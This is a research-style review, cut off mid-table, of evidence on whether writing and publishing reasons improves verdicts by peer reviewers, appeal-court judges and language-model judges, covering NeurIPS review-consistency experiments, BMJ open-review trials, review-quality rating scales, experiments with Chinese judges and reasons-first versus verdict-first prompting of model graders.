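# Do Stated Reasons and Published Reviews Improve Judgments? Evidence from Peer Review, Courts and Language-Model Judges

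## How reviewers, courts and language-model judges give reasons

Scientific journals, appeal courts and software developers all rely on verdicts that nobody can check against an answer key. A peer reviewer advises a journal to accept or reject a paper. An appeal court upholds or overturns a lower court's decision. A language model, a program that generates text, grades an essay or picks the better of two answers. This report calls each of them a judge, and calls a language model that scores or compares work a language-model judge.

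Institutions try to keep such verdicts good by making the judge state reasons and by publishing those reasons. The stated reasons, or rationale, are the text the judge offers to support the verdict. They can differ from the operative reasons, which are the factors that changed the verdict, whether or not the judge mentions them. For example, a reviewer might reject a paper because the author works at an obscure university, but write that the sample is too small. The sample size is then a stated reason but not an operative one, even if the sample really is too small. Stated reasons are faithful when they match the operative ones.

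### How each judge reaches a verdict

In machine learning, conferences play much of the role that journals play in other fields, and they review full papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes reviewing at NeurIPS 2021, one of the largest of these conferences. Authors submitted 9,122 anonymous papers, and nearly all received at least three reviews. Each reviewer filled in a form with a summary, a free-text main review, a rating from 1 to 10 and a confidence score from 1 to 5. The authors had a week to reply, and then the reviewers discussed the paper. An area chair, a senior committee member responsible for a batch of papers, recommended a decision and wrote a meta-review to explain it. Senior area chairs compared decisions across batches, and the program chairs who ran the conference made the final decisions.

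Reasons and verdicts are only loosely connected at several points in this process. Area chairs could recommend a decision that the reviews did not clearly support, provided they justified it. When the comparison across batches moved a paper over the acceptance threshold, the area chair often had to edit an existing meta-review. Nine papers seem to have been rejected with the note "can be bumped down" still attached.

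A journal follows the same process with fewer people. An editor chooses reviewers, collects their reports and decides. In *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers*, Kowalczuk, Dudbridge and colleagues (2015) studied BioMed Central journals, where reviewers chose among six recommendations. Two of the six included a reason: reject because the advance is too small, and reject because the science is unsound. The editor doesn't have to follow the reviewer's recommendation, and the two may have different reasons for their judgments. Authors and editors read the reports, but other people can read them only if the journal publishes them.

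An appeal court reviews an existing decision and usually takes no new evidence. The judges, usually three in US federal appeal courts, read the record of the earlier case and both sides' written arguments, and they may hear the lawyers in person. They then confer and vote. One judge from the majority drafts an opinion and circulates it, and the others join it, ask for changes, or write separately to agree on other grounds or to dissent. Judges mostly vote before the opinion is written, but one who finds its reasoning unsound can still change sides. The opinion's readers include the parties, the lower court, any higher court that takes the case, and later judges and lawyers who look to it for the law. In a common-law system, an appeal court's reasons bind or guide later cases, a role that peer reviews do not have. Courts would therefore have grounds to publish their opinions even if publication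 did not improve the verdicts.

For a language-model judge, a developer writes a prompt, the text that the model receives as input. It contains the work to be judged, some criteria and an instruction to return a score or to name the better of two pieces. The model generates its output piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it. The rationale can therefore influence the score in a reasons-first format, but not in a verdict-first format, where the model produces the score before the rationale. Some models also generate a chain of thought, meaning text on the way to the answer, before the visible output begins, so they may reason before the verdict even in a verdict-first format. Often nobody reads the rationale. A program extracts the score and averages it with thousands of others, and the developer may look at a few rationales when the averages seem odd.

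### Open reports and open identities

The word "open" is used for two different policies. Open reports are reviews that anyone may read, with or without the reviewer's name. Open identities mean that the authors or the public learn who the reviewer was. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel, Barwich and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, using "transparent review" for publishing the reviews and editorial letters and "signed reviews" for sharing names.

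Open reports and open identities can each exist without the other. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (Rao, Payan and colleagues, 2025) sorts machine-learning conferences into closed, partially open and fully open, according to whether the public can read no reviews, only those of accepted papers, or all of them. Reviewers stay anonymous in all three systems, so even the fully open conferences don't reveal identities. *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999) reports a trial of the reverse arrangement at the medical journal *BMJ*, in which some reviewers agreed to be named to the authors but to no one else. A later *BMJ* trial, reported in *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers* (van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans, 2010), combined the two policies by warning reviewers that their signed reports might appear on the web.

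Studies do not always separate disclosing identities from publishing reports. Kowalczuk and colleagues define open peer review as a system in which authors and reviewers know each other's identity. At their main example of an open journal, *BMC Infectious Diseases*, reviewers also had to agree that their signed reports would be published if the paper was accepted. An effect of openness at such a journal could come from the names, the publication or both.

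### Four premises

Supporters of openness have long borrowed their argument from the courts. In the 2010 trial, van Rooyen and colleagues cite the editor Drummond Rennie, who held that editors and reviewers are judges and that history shows justice to be "ill served by secrecy". Spelled out, the case for making judges give reasons and for publishing them rests on four separate premises:

1. Writing reasons makes the judge decide better (the writing premise).
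2. The stated reasons are the operative ones (the faithfulness premise).
3. Expecting readers makes the judge more careful (the audience premise).
4. Readers can use the reasons to find bad verdicts (the inspection premise).

Each of these claims can be true without the others. Suppose a reviewer drafts a long report, notices while drafting that the main proof has a gap, and changes the recommendation. Writing has improved the verdict, even if the prospect of readers played no part. The verdict is still better if the reviewer then deletes the draft and sends the editor three vague lines that give readers nothing to inspect and may not mention the gap.

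A reviewer can faithfully report the reason for a careless verdict. For example, a reviewer might reject a paper because its argument did not convince them, and write exactly that. They wrote the reason after making the decision, and writing it did not change the decision. An outsider who reads it cannot tell whether the argument was weak or the reviewer was tired.

The audience premise is more about how carefully reviewers read a paper than about what they write. A reviewer who knows that colleagues will see the report may read the paper twice and recompute a table, then write a guarded paragraph that omits the deciding reason. The reviewer only has to expect readers, so this effect would occur even if nobody opened the report. A policy of open identities without open reports depends almost entirely on this premise, since the public still has nothing to read.

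Inspection does not require a sincere judge. If a reviewer rejects a rival's paper out of jealousy and claims that the third lemma is false, anyone competent can check the lemma, find that it holds and conclude that the verdict lacks support, without knowing about the jealousy. But unfaithful reasons can still reduce inspectability, the degree to which an outsider can find a bad verdict by reading the reasons. If the jealous reviewer had instead cited a real but trivial flaw, a reader would see a true statement and a verdict that appeared to follow from it.

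Aczel and colleagues describe the main argument against signed reviews, which is that reviewers may soften their criticism of powerful researchers for fear of retaliation, or sign favorable reviews to win goodwill. An audience would then change what reviewers write, and perhaps what they recommend, without making them more careful. They leave open whether compulsory signing makes reviews more positive.

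### Later outcomes and selection effects

Any test of these premises needs a measure of quality, but Aczel and colleagues point out that researchers have no agreed definition of review quality, and so no standard to measure against. Studies instead use four substitutes: later outcomes, agreement between independent judges, cue tests, and ratings of the report.

The usual later outcome for papers is citations. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) followed up the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2014, when they were its program chairs. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' quality scores had no significant correlation with citations seven years later (0.05, with a standard error of about the same size). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They conclude that the reviewers were better at recognizing weak papers than strong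 ones.

Citations measure attention, though, and a paper can attract attention for reasons that have little to do with its merits. Reviewers' confidence in their own assessments predicted citations better than their quality scores did (0.25 for accepted papers), and Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing raises both confidence and citations. Acceptance also brings readers, which makes it hard to compare accepted papers with rejected ones. In addition, accepted papers all scored fairly high, and correlations within a narrow range of scores tend to be low even when the scores are informative. For courts, the natural outcome measure is reversal by a higher court, which covers only cases that someone appeals further.

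Later outcomes are also subject to selection effects, which are differences caused by who chose openness rather than by openness itself. If careful reviewers are more willing to publish their reports, published reports will look better than unpublished ones even where publication changes nobody's behavior. *On the peer review reports* (2023) finds that papers with longer reports later receive more citations. However, its reports come from Publons, a site where reviewers log their reviews, and the paper warns that correcting for the make-up of the sample does not remove selection bias.

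Randomization only partly solves this problem. In the 2010 *BMJ* trial, van Rooyen and colleagues could randomize only reviewers willing to have their signed reports published, and they note that these may already have been the more careful reviewers. The comparison within the trial is still fair, but it may understate how much a warning about publication would affect reviewers in general.

### Agreement between independent judges

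If two judges reach opposite verdicts on the same work, at least one is wrong, if a right answer exists. The NeurIPS program chairs have tested for such disagreement twice, each time by sending a random tenth of the submissions to two independent committees.

In 2014 the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (25.9%). In 2021, Beygelzimer and colleagues report, they disagreed on 203 of 882 (23.0%). Each committee in 2021 accepted about 22.7% of the papers, and two committees accepting papers at random at that rate would have disagreed on 35.1% (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). The committees therefore agreed more often than chance would predict, but one rejected about half (50.6%) of the papers that the other accepted. The share in 2014 was similar, with a wide margin of error. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that a second committee would also accept between 38% and a little over 60% of the accepted papers.

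Much of the disagreement concerns borderline papers. If near misses count as agreement, the 2021 figure falls to 16.0%. The chairs who handled the disputed papers could compare both sets of reviews afterwards. In 48% of their answers, they said the paper could have gone either way, and in only 7% they said the other committee had been right. On 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions. These figures may be somewhat skewed because authors knew about both copies, and some argued harder for the one with the better scores.

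These experiments measure how much reviewers differ before anyone changes the rules about giving reasons or publishing reviews. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after adjusting for each reviewer's general harshness, about half the remaining variation in the 2014 scores was opinion that the other reviewers did not share. Agreement appears no higher at journals. Aczel and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 45 studies in which the average correlation between two reviewers' ratings of the same manuscript was 0.34.

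Disagreement between two committees gives only a minimum error rate, because both can make the same mistake. If each paper had a right answer, one verdict in every split decision was wrong, so at least 203 of the 1,764 verdicts in the 2021 experiment, about 11.5%, were wrong. Cortes and Lawrence imagine committees that accept papers according to the number of references, which would agree perfectly and judge badly. They add that if errors are unavoidable, scattered errors may be preferable to errors that always fall on the same type of paper. Agreement between two runs of one language-model judge is especially weak evidence that either is right, because the runs share their training.

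### Cue tests

A cue test holds the work fixed, changes a detail that should not matter and checks whether the verdict changes. For example, a developer can swap the order of two answers shown to a language-model judge. Aczel and colleagues describe a similar test at a computer-science conference, where reviewers who could see names and affiliations were more likely to recommend papers from famous authors, top universities and top companies than reviewers who could not.

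A cue test needs no answer key, and it can expose a reason that affects verdicts even though no judge would state it. But it covers only one detail at a time. A judge who ignores the author's name may still be swayed by the length of the paper, and a judge who accepts everything passes every cue test. The test also assumes that the detail is irrelevant, which people can dispute. An author's record, for example, might be some evidence of whether the data are sound. Verdicts also vary from one occasion to the next, so the experimenter has to repeat the comparison often enough to separate the effect of the cue from that variation.

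### Ratings of the report

Most trials in journals have used the remaining substitute, which is to have someone read the review and grade it. The standard scale, used in the *BMJ* trials, is the Review Quality Instrument, which Kowalczuk and colleagues reproduce in full. Its eight questions, each scored from 1 to 5, cover the importance of the research question, originality, the strengths and weaknesses of the method, the writing and presentation, how constructive the comments are, whether the reviewer backs them up with examples from the paper, the interpretation of the results, and the tone. The overall score is the mean of the first seven, excluding tone.

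In the 2010 trial, two editors graded each report without knowing which group the reviewer belonged to, and the paper's author also graded it. Van Rooyen and colleagues treated 0.4 points on the 1-to-5 scale, a tenth of its range, as the smallest difference an editor should care about.

Raters agree only moderately. The usual measure, weighted kappa, is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. *Tools used to assess the quality of peer review reports* (Superchi, González and colleagues, 2019) lists a value of 0.83 from the instrument's early development and values between 0.38 and 0.67 for the separate questions in a later version. Kowalczuk and colleagues found a value of about 0.4.

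*A structured, journal-led peer-review mentoring program enhances peer review training* raises a larger problem, which is that the instrument records whether a reviewer addressed a topic but not whether the comment was accurate. A reviewer who praises a faulty method at length can score well on the question about method. Other scales have much the same weakness. Superchi and colleagues found 24 tools for grading reviews, none of which defined quality. Of the 18 tools with more than one item, 11 had an item on whether the comments were detailed or thorough, and one had an item on comments about the statistics. *Development of ARCADIA*, which describes a newer scale, defines a good report as one that helps editors reach a fair decision and authors improve the manuscript.

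Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, tested whether raters grade a review higher when it is longer but says nothing more. They took ten real reviews from NeurIPS 2022 and padded a copy of each by repeating section headings, copying the paper's abstract and restating the summary, which raised the average length from 268 to 755 words. They then randomly assigned 458 experienced reviewers and meta-reviewers to grade either the original or the padded version. The originals averaged 3.73 on a 7-point scale and the padded versions 4.29. The gain was largest on whether the review covered everything it should. Participants had volunteered and nothing depended on their grades, so raters with more at stake might judge more carefully. The paper also cites recent work in which language models that grade text strongly prefer longer answers.

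Authors are even less suited to grading reviews of their own papers. Goldberg and colleagues matched pairs of reviews in which the same author graded an "accept" and a "reject" for the same paper. The two reviews were similar in length, and outsiders had graded them within a point of each other. Authors graded the favorable review 1.4 points higher on average. When two people graded the same two reviews and neither called a tie, they disagreed about which was better roughly 30% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

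Ratings of reviews still have some value. Goldberg and colleagues mention an older experiment in which reviewers received a fictitious manuscript with known flaws. Editors gave somewhat higher grades to reviews that caught more of the flaws, though a grade can also rise without the review being any better.

### An invented example

A hypothetical journal receives 200 papers a year and gets one report on each. The figures are made up, and the example assumes we can tell which recommendations are wrong. In the first year, the reports average 250 words and 40 of the 200 recommendations are wrong. The journal then announces that it will publish all reports, and in the second year they average 750 words.

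One of the 40 mistakes is a recommendation to accept a paper that counts some patients twice. The reviewer misses the double counting in both years, but in the second year adds a paragraph on why the disease is important, a few lines on earlier studies and a list of unclear sentences. An editor grades the two reviews on the Review Quality Instrument as follows.

| Question | First year | Second year |
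|---|---|---|
| Importance of the research question | 2 | 4 |
| Originality | 2 | 3 |
| Strengths and weaknesses of the method | 3 | 3 |
| Writing and presentation | 2 | 4 |
| Constructive comments | 3 | 3 |
| Comments supported with examples | 3 | 3 |
| Interpretation of the results | 3 | 3 |
| Mean | 2.57 | 3.29 |

The score has risen by 0.71, well above the 0.4 that the *BMJ* editors regarded as meaningful. Three extra points across the seven questions would have been enough to pass that threshold. If the other reviewers respond in the same way, the journal can truthfully report that its reviews are longer and that blinded editors rate them higher, even though 40 of 200 recommendations (20%) are still wrong. Anyone trying to find those 40 from the reports now has to read 150,000 words instead of 50,000.

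## Do judges decide better when they write reasons first?

Lawyers who argue that writing reasons improves decisions often cite an experience they call "it won't write". A judge settles on an outcome, starts drafting the opinion, finds that the argument doesn't hold together and changes the outcome. The US judge Richard Posner wrote that reasoning can seem sound in the head but "half-baked when written down". In the dissertation *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, Liu (2016) collects several such accounts and notes that nobody had tested the idea rigorously. The accounts are weak evidence by themselves, because a judge is more likely to remember an opinion that fell apart in drafting than a poor decision that turned out to be easy to justify.

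The psychological explanation relies on a distinction between fast, intuitive thinking, often called System 1, and slow, deliberate thinking, called System 2. Emotional reactions to the people in a case come from fast thinking. Writing takes effort, so it should prompt slow thinking and give the judge a chance to correct a legally irrelevant reaction.

### Liu's experiments with sitting judges

Liu recruited 145 sitting judges from Zhejiang province at a training course in Hangzhou in September 2016. During class, they read short invented cases on their own laptops and tablets, gave a verdict and a sentence, and rated their confidence. When asked whether feelings about litigants influenced their decisions, 12.5% of them answered "never" and 60.9% answered "only in extreme circumstances".

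In the main case, three men rob a woman in her car and flee on a motorcycle. She drives after them to recover her wallet and hits the motorcycle, and one of the men later dies. Under Chinese law she is not guilty if she acted in legitimate self-defense, and guilty of manslaughter if her defense was excessive. A randomly chosen group of judges also read that she was a government official, that the 80,360 yuan in the wallet came from a bribe she had solicited that day, and that a separate trial would deal with the bribe. The bribe has no bearing on self-defense, so this is a cue test.

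Liu also randomly assigned judges to one of three procedures. Some decided straight away, some had to write their reasons first, and some had to wait one minute, without writing, before opening the decision page. The table gives the average sentence in years, time taken and confidence in the decision.

| Procedure | Sentence, bribe mentioned | Sentence, no bribe | Gap | Time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
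| Decide straight away | 2.04 | 0.74 | 1.30 | 206 seconds | 71.6% |
| Write reasons first | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 322 seconds | 64.4% |
| Wait one minute first | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 284 seconds | 65.7% |

Judges who decided straight away gave the corrupt official almost 16 months more than the woman whose case involved no bribe. Among judges who wrote first, the difference was about four months. Nearly all of the change came from lighter sentences for the official. We would expect this if writing weakened a bias against the official. If writing had simply made judges more lenient, both sentences should have fallen.

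The statistical evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The gap was statistically significant among judges who decided straight away and not among those who wrote first, but this doesn't establish that the two gaps differ. The difference between them, 0.96 years, was significant only at the 10% level, which means that if writing had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large up to one time in ten. In the published article, *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, Liu (2018) states that judges who wrote first were "significantly less affected" by the stimulus, which is a stronger claim than the dissertation's figures support.

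Writing reasons first had a less clear effect on verdicts than on sentences. Among judges who decided straight away, 70.8% convicted the official and 55.6% convicted the other woman. With 24 and 27 judges in the two groups, that difference was not statistically significant. Among judges who wrote reasons first, 57.1% convicted the official and 60.0% convicted the other woman.

A procedure could shrink the gap in the main case by making judges ignore every vivid detail, including those that should affect the sentence. To test for this, the same 145 judges decided a second case, about a poor worker who stole 23,172 yuan from his co-workers after his employer had delayed his wages for three months. Some judges read that he had recently served ten months for theft, and Chinese law requires a longer sentence for a repeat offender. This detail added 1.05 years to the sentence when judges decided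 straight away, 1.01 years when they wrote first and 0.85 years when they waited. Liu concludes that writing and waiting reduce only the influence of factors that the law excludes. I think the evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the standard error on the change was about half a year, so writing could have removed almost the whole legitimate gap or nearly doubled it.

The published article adds an experiment in which judges leave the writing of reasons to someone else, much as many judges leave the drafting of opinions to their law clerks. Liu finds that delegation reinforces the bias. A court's written opinions may therefore not be proof of careful judging, because judges whose clerks write them may not get the benefit of writing.

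### Is it the writing or the time?

Judges who waited a minute and wrote nothing ended up with the same gap as judges who wrote. If that result is right, a compulsory wait could achieve most of what writing achieved in this experiment. The timings are consistent with this, since judges who had to wait took 78 seconds longer than those who decided straight away, and judges who had to write took 116 seconds longer, some of which they spent typing. A court or journal that only wanted to remove bias could then do so in less time by making its judges wait before deciding, although outsiders would have no written reasons to read.

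This reading calls for caution because only 41 judges were in the two waiting groups, and the test of whether waiting narrowed the gap was not significant even at the 10% level. With numbers this small, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate advantage for writing. Writing and waiting may also have affected verdicts differently. Judges who wrote first convicted the two women at nearly equal rates, but among judges who waited, the rates still differed by 14.3 percentage points, about as much as among those who decided straight away. Liu describes this as an unresolved puzzle and calls the evidence that writing works through deliberation only "prima facie".

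It's also unclear whether waiting and giving reasons are different activities. A judge who has just read a case and cannot yet answer will probably go over the arguments, which amounts to giving reasons without writing them down. To separate the effect of time from the effect of reasoning, an experimenter would have to make some judges spend the minute on an unrelated task.

Another essay in the dissertation comes close to this, with four experiments on 184 Chinese judges using cases in which sympathy and the law conflict. In one case, a poor man rushing his pregnant wife to the hospital on a motorcycle hits a pedestrian, who then spends 56 days in treatment. The law requires him to pay more compensation than he can easily afford. One group of judges wrote their reasons before the verdict and the other afterwards, so the comparison isolates the effect of order. The judges who wrote reasons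 first kept closer to the law.

Two of the other experiments had similar results with no extra writing about the case. Judges made less impulsive decisions when they read the legal arguments in a more formal style, or when they first had to answer a difficult question about a legal definition unrelated to the case. The benefit may therefore come from anything that puts judges in a formal frame of mind, including writing reasons. The fourth experiment told judges that law students at Peking University would discuss their decisions anonymously. This made no difference, and Liu suspects either that the manipulation was too weak or that publicity without names doesn't affect judges much.

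The delegation result is harder to explain by time alone. A judge who expects a clerk to supply the justification has as much time to think as a judge who simply decides, so if only time mattered, delegation should leave the bias unchanged instead of strengthening it. A more natural explanation is that judges check their reactions when they expect to have to defend them, and stop checking when someone else will defend them. Waiting could still help judges who know the decision is entirely their own.

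The confidence ratings partly support the idea that judges were checking themselves. In the main case, judges who wrote or waited were six to seven points less confident than those who decided straight away. Liu interprets the lower confidence as a sign that judges had noticed an objection to their intuition. In the theft case, where intuition and law agreed, writing didn't lower confidence and may have raised it slightly.

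### When the rule and justice conflict

Everyone agrees that a bribe has nothing to do with self-defense, but in the motorcycle case people can reasonably disagree about whether a court should reduce the compensation that a poor man owes. Liu treats the decision closer to the law as the more careful one, but someone who thinks courts should soften harsh rules would disagree.

Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, call a case hard when the formal legal rule conflicts with a fair outcome for the parties, and easy when it doesn't. In four preregistered experiments, they test whether having to give reasons changes how willing people are to depart from the rule in a hard case. They also test whether giving reasons changes the influence of precedent. In one set-up, participants decide an easy case after an earlier court departed from the rule in a hard one. In the other, they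 decide a hard case after an earlier court applied the rule in an easy one.

In a later preprint, *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compare language models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. They report that requiring reasons had little effect on the models, "in contrast to humans", so the requirement seems to change what people decide.

Whether the change is an improvement depends on a view about law that experiments cannot settle. Katz and Zamir describe the usual expectation that writing, and the accountability it brings, will make judges think harder and follow legal norms more closely. If the requirement does make judges apply the rule more often, people who want judges to leave exceptions to the legislature will call that a gain, while people who want judges to prevent unjust outcomes will call it a loss. If it makes judges apply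 the rule less often, each group will take the opposite view.

### The argument for more written opinions

Before anyone had run these experiments, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007) argued in *Blinking on the Bench* that courts should require judges to write opinions more often. Guthrie and Rachlinski are law professors, and Wistrich is a federal magistrate judge. They based their proposal on the claim that judges decide mostly by intuition and sometimes override it by deliberating.

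They support this with experiments on trial judges. On a short quiz where each question has a tempting wrong answer, judges did about as well as other well-educated adults, and more years on the bench didn't help. A settlement demand that judges should have ignored influenced the damages they set. In another experiment, 165 judges read about a trial court that had dismissed a prisoner's lawsuit and penalized the prisoner for filing it. Each judge then learned one of three results of the prisoner's appeal, picked at random, and said which result had been the most likely beforehand. Of the judges told that the appeal court had upheld the penalty, 81.5% said that result had been the most likely, compared with 40.4% and 27.8% of those told of the other two results.

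Guthrie and colleagues accept that intuition can be excellent, as it is in chess grandmasters, but argue that it becomes reliable only with fast and accurate feedback, which judges rarely get. A judge who releases a defendant before trial may never learn whether the defendant turned up. Most litigants don't appeal, those who do may wait years for a decision, and appeals courts often defer to the trial judge. Guthrie and colleagues therefore conclude that judges should use deliberation to check their intuitions, and that writing an opinion is one way to make them do it. Where a full opinion isn't feasible, they suggest that judges state their reasons before announcing the result.

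The article's argument is weak where it infers that writing would help judges because intuition misleads them. Its experiments measure how far judges rely on intuition, but they don't compare judges who write with judges who don't. For the benefits of writing, the article relies on testimony from judges, such as Roger Traynor's remark that in sixteen years he had found no better test of a solution than putting it into writing, and on a psychological literature that it calls mixed. Liu's experiments provide a little of the missing evidence.

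One of the article's results also points to a different remedy. Judges had to decide whether a police officer had good enough grounds to search a car. Some decided before the search, and others after learning that the officer had found ten pounds of methamphetamine and a murder weapon. Knowing the outcome might be expected to make the search look more justified, but 27.7% of these judges approved it, only slightly more than the 23.9% approval among judges who didn't know. Guthrie and colleagues suggest that the detailed rules on searches made the judges think carefully. If so, good rules can have the effect they hope opinion writing will have.

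They also acknowledge a drawback of their proposal. Judges with heavy caseloads fall back on intuition, and writing opinions takes an enormous amount of time, so a judge who has to write ten more a month may decide everything else faster. Zamir, in *With no reason*, argues instead that the parties to a civil dispute should be able to agree, with the court's approval, to a ruling without reasons, partly because this would ease the burden on courts.

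### When giving reasons makes a choice worse

In some experiments, explaining a choice made it worse. Guthrie and colleagues cite a 1991 study by Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler in which people who had to give reasons for their choice of strawberry jam were less likely to prefer the jams that experts preferred. In a later study by Wilson and others, people who thought carefully before choosing a poster to take home were less pleased with it than people who followed their intuition.

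The psychologist Robin Hogarth, whom the article quotes, suggests that when people have to explain a choice, they change it if it doesn't fit the reasons they can produce. Someone might love a jam for its flavor but find words only for its texture, and so rank the jams by texture. Writing reasons then pushes people towards the option that is easiest to defend.

Peer review seems quite prone to giving too much weight to whatever is easiest to describe. A reviewer might read a paper with an odd, promising idea and one missing comparison. The reviewer can describe the missing comparison in one clear sentence, but the idea's promise is hard to put into words. After writing a page, the reviewer may find that the criticisms look solid and the praise looks vague, and lower the score. The reviewer's judgment before writing might have been closer to the truth.

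For the same reason, "it won't write" is an ambiguous sign. Drafting can stop a judge from reaching a decision that has no good argument behind it, but it can also stop a correct decision whose grounds are hard to put into words. It does nothing against a bad decision that a respectable argument can support, and trained lawyers are good at finding such arguments. In experiments with Chinese judges, Liu and Li's *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (2019) found that those influenced by factors outside the law may use a range of legal techniques to justify the result. In an experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, which Liu describes, judges swayed by a defendant's character didn't mention it in their reasons, though they wrote those reasons only after reaching a verdict.

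The main reply is that the effect of giving reasons depends on the task. John McMackin and Paul Slovic found that giving reasons made people worse at judging which advertisements others would like, but better at estimating the length of the Amazon. Guthrie and colleagues suspect that most judicial decisions resemble the second task, and Liu calls judging "typically an analytical task". I think this is right for checking whether a claim meets a legal test or whether a proof is valid. It's less convincing for rating the originality of a paper or deciding whether a witness is lying. Guthrie and colleagues allow that, in judging whether a witness is lying, an immediate impression may be more accurate than later reflection.

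A court owes the parties a decision that it can justify from the law, so an outcome that nobody can defend on legal grounds is arguably wrong for that reason alone. But a scientific paper can be right even if the reviewer can't say why it looked promising.

Other studies suggest that the kind of reasons matters. Liu cites an experiment by William Sieck and Frank Yates in which people who wrote out their thinking were less influenced by how the experimenters framed a choice. In another experiment, car experts estimating a price were less influenced by an irrelevant starting figure when they discussed reasons against it. The experts were looking for what was wrong with the figure, not justifying a choice they had already made. The usual instruction to "give your reasons" doesn't require people to look for flaws.

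### What the experiments can't settle

All the experiments with judges in this section use invented cases. Engel (2022) explains in *Judicial Decision-Making*, a survey of experiments on judging, that researchers do this partly by choice, because removing the context of a real trial lets them rule out other explanations. They also do it partly out of necessity, because courts can't easily assign real litigants to better and worse procedures at random.

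Liu's judges spent an average of three and a half to five and a half minutes on the main case, with nothing at stake. In a real case, a judge has more material, more time and stronger incentives to get it right. Liu points out that real judges may therefore be less biased than they appear in experiments. Writing would also help them less, because a judge who has already thought about a case for three weeks gains little from one more minute. Liu's sample was also young, with an average age of 34, and came from a single province, and the result on writing depends largely on one bribery scenario.

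We also cannot use the results to estimate how many judgments would improve in real courts. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017), in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, review experiments and studies of actual decisions and conclude that no study gives a usable estimate of how many cases are distorted by bias. They add that researchers have probably focused too much on judges' failings.

The largest gap is between reducing bias and reaching the correct verdict. In Liu's main case, the woman's defense either was excessive or wasn't, regardless of the bribe. If one verdict is correct, the share of judges who got it wrong is at least the share in the minority, as with the split committees at NeurIPS. Among judges who decided straight away, 32 of 51 convicted, so at least 19 of them, or 37%, were wrong. Among judges who wrote their reasons first, between 57% and 60% convicted, depending on the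 version they read, so at least 40% were wrong. The difference between 37% and 40% is far too small to suggest that writing did any harm. Writing made judges treat the two women more alike, but it didn't bring them any closer to agreeing on whether either woman was guilty.

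## Do language-model judges decide better when they reason first?

Liu's experiments left open whether writing helps or whether any delay would help as much, because people keep thinking while they wait. The question is easier to test with language-model judges. A developer can have one model judge the same work thousands of times, asking for its reasons either before or after the verdict, and count how often the verdict is right.

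### Why the order matters

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing the probability of each possible next token from the text so far. A rationale can therefore change the verdict only if the model writes the rationale first.

Let x be the prompt, including the work under judgment, r a rationale and v a verdict. When the model writes its reasons first, the probability of a verdict is

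P(v | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) × P(v | x, r)

When the model reasons first, the probability of a verdict v given a prompt x is a sum over every rationale r the model might write. Each term is the probability that the model writes that rationale, multiplied by the probability of the verdict given the prompt and the rationale. In a verdict-first format, the model draws v from the prompt alone and then draws a rationale from P(r | x, v), so the verdict is already fixed when the model writes the rationale.

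In an invented example, a judge compares two answers to an arithmetic question, where answer A contains a mistake and answer B is correct. When the judge gives only a verdict, it picks B 55% of the time. When it writes reasons first, it mentions the mistake in 60% of its rationales and then picks B 95% of the time. In the other 40%, it misses the mistake, praises A's clear layout, and then picks B only 40% of the time. Overall, it picks B with probability 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.73, well above the 0.55 for a bare verdict. If it had mentioned the mistake in only 20% of its rationales, the total would have been 0.51, slightly worse than the bare verdict. Whether reasoning first helps or hurts therefore depends on whether the model's rationales usually contain something a quick verdict misses or something misleading.

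The prompt x in the formula includes the instructions, so it differs between formats, which complicates experiments that compare them. If a prompt asks for a verdict followed by an explanation, the request for an explanation can affect the verdict, even though the explanation itself comes too late to do so.

### Four set-ups

Studies of language-model judges use four arrangements:

- **Bare verdict.** The prompt asks for a score or a choice and nothing else.
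- **Verdict, then reasons.** A prompt that *BoRP* (2026) reproduces tells the model to formulate a rationale and then assign a score based on it, but the required output is a single line with the score first. Unless the model reasons out of sight, it has to produce the score before it has written any of the rationale.
- **Reasons, then verdict.** The main prompt used by Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, asks for an explanation and then a final letter for the better answer.
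- **Trained reasoning.** Developers train some models to write a long chain of thought before any answer. Several of these models have a switch for this "thinking" mode, so an experimenter can compare the same model with and without it.

Before language-model judges were trained to reason, developers prompted models to write out intermediate steps, mostly on mathematics and logic problems. They later trained models to do this unprompted.

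Models do not always follow these arrangements. *Thinking Inertia* (2026), which covers more than 570,000 outputs from models including GPT-5.4 and several Qwen models, finds that models keep reasoning when told not to. An experiment's "no reasoning" condition may therefore contain some reasoning. Conversely, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), a group at Meta and Yale University, noticed in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that the smallest model they tested often skipped its thinking even with the mode switched on.

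### Thinking and non-thinking Qwen 3 judges

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small models from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The models had to pick the better of two answers, using pairs from RewardBench with a known winner. The pairs cover ordinary chat, hard chat (where the answers differ subtly), safety and reasoning. Each model saw every pair in both orders, and the prompt was the same whether or not the model reasoned first.

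They also gave the non-thinking judges several kinds of help, including solved examples, a list of criteria (a rubric), a reference answer from a stronger model, and a combination of repeated verdicts. The table shows the largest judge's accuracy, averaged over the four categories, and how much computation it needed relative to the plain non-thinking version.

| Set-up (4-billion-parameter judge) | Average accuracy | Computing cost |
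|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking | 79.1% | 1× |
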